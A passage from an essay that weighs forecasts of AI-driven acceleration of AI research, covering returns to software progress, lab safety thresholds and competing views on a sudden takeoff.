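| Software explosion, r well above 1 | Doublings of software get shorter as AI takes over research, even with hardware fixed | AI does most of the research, but doublings get longer |
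| Diminishing returns, r below 1 | An early speed-up fades unless hardware keeps growing | Doublings keep getting shorter for several rounds on fixed hardware |
| Computing power as a tight bottleneck | Extra automated researchers add little without more chips | Teams with randomly reduced computing budgets make almost as much progress |
| AI Futures Project's forecast | Coding uplift keeps compounding, and AI surpasses human AI researchers in 2027 | Uplift levels off, or 2028 begins with companies still relying on their human researchers |

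The last row makes an exception for deliberate slowdowns, which is fair because a company that stops training models isn't testing the forecast. But AI companies now talk openly about pausing, so the forecasters should say beforehand how much delay a pause of a given length would excuse.

To estimate r, outsiders would need data that companies mostly keep private. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing the share of its research that AI performs and how it allocates its computing power. Those figures, combined with a consistent measure of software progress, would provide much of what is needed. The software measure may become the least reliable part. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting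 harder to measure as they improve.

Companies have also started to write thresholds into their safety policies. According to Cotra, Anthropic's threshold is reached when progress is twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early warning threshold by July, though it agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe. This threshold marks a large speed-up, so crossing it doesn't show that r is above 1.

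### A sudden jump from a new kind of AI

If the takeoff models are right and software doublings keep getting shorter through 2027 until AI surpasses people at everything, the takeoff would probably be fast by Christiano's test, because world output is still growing at about 3 per cent a year. Yudkowsky would then deserve credit for arguing in 2008 that AI research done by AI could feed back on itself explosively.

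But Yudkowsky and Byrnes have also argued that the decisive system will be a new kind of AI, perhaps a neglected prototype, and that today's systems tell us little about it. The success of the returns models would be poor evidence for this claim, because these models assume that existing methods improve step by step, and their supporters look for the effect in the largest companies' ordinary research. If Byrnes, who expected language models to level off, gave a probability of 0.3 that they would drive ever faster research, and a supporter of the returns models gave 0.7, then observing such acceleration would shift the odds against his view by a factor of 2.3.

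Reasoning models are a modest example of a new method causing a jump. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that they brought a one-off gain on three measures, followed by a trend two to three times as steep, but no acceleration on a fourth. So new methods can break a trend, as Yudkowsky said. But this one extended existing language models, and several companies adopted it without any of them taking over the world.

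Automated researchers might also discover a new kind of AI much sooner than people would. In that case Byrnes could be right about how AGI works, but research would have sped up first, which would have been a warning. Even if r turned out to be below 1 for today's systems, a different design could have better returns. Someone who holds on to the older claim for that reason can't also count the returns models' successes as support for it.
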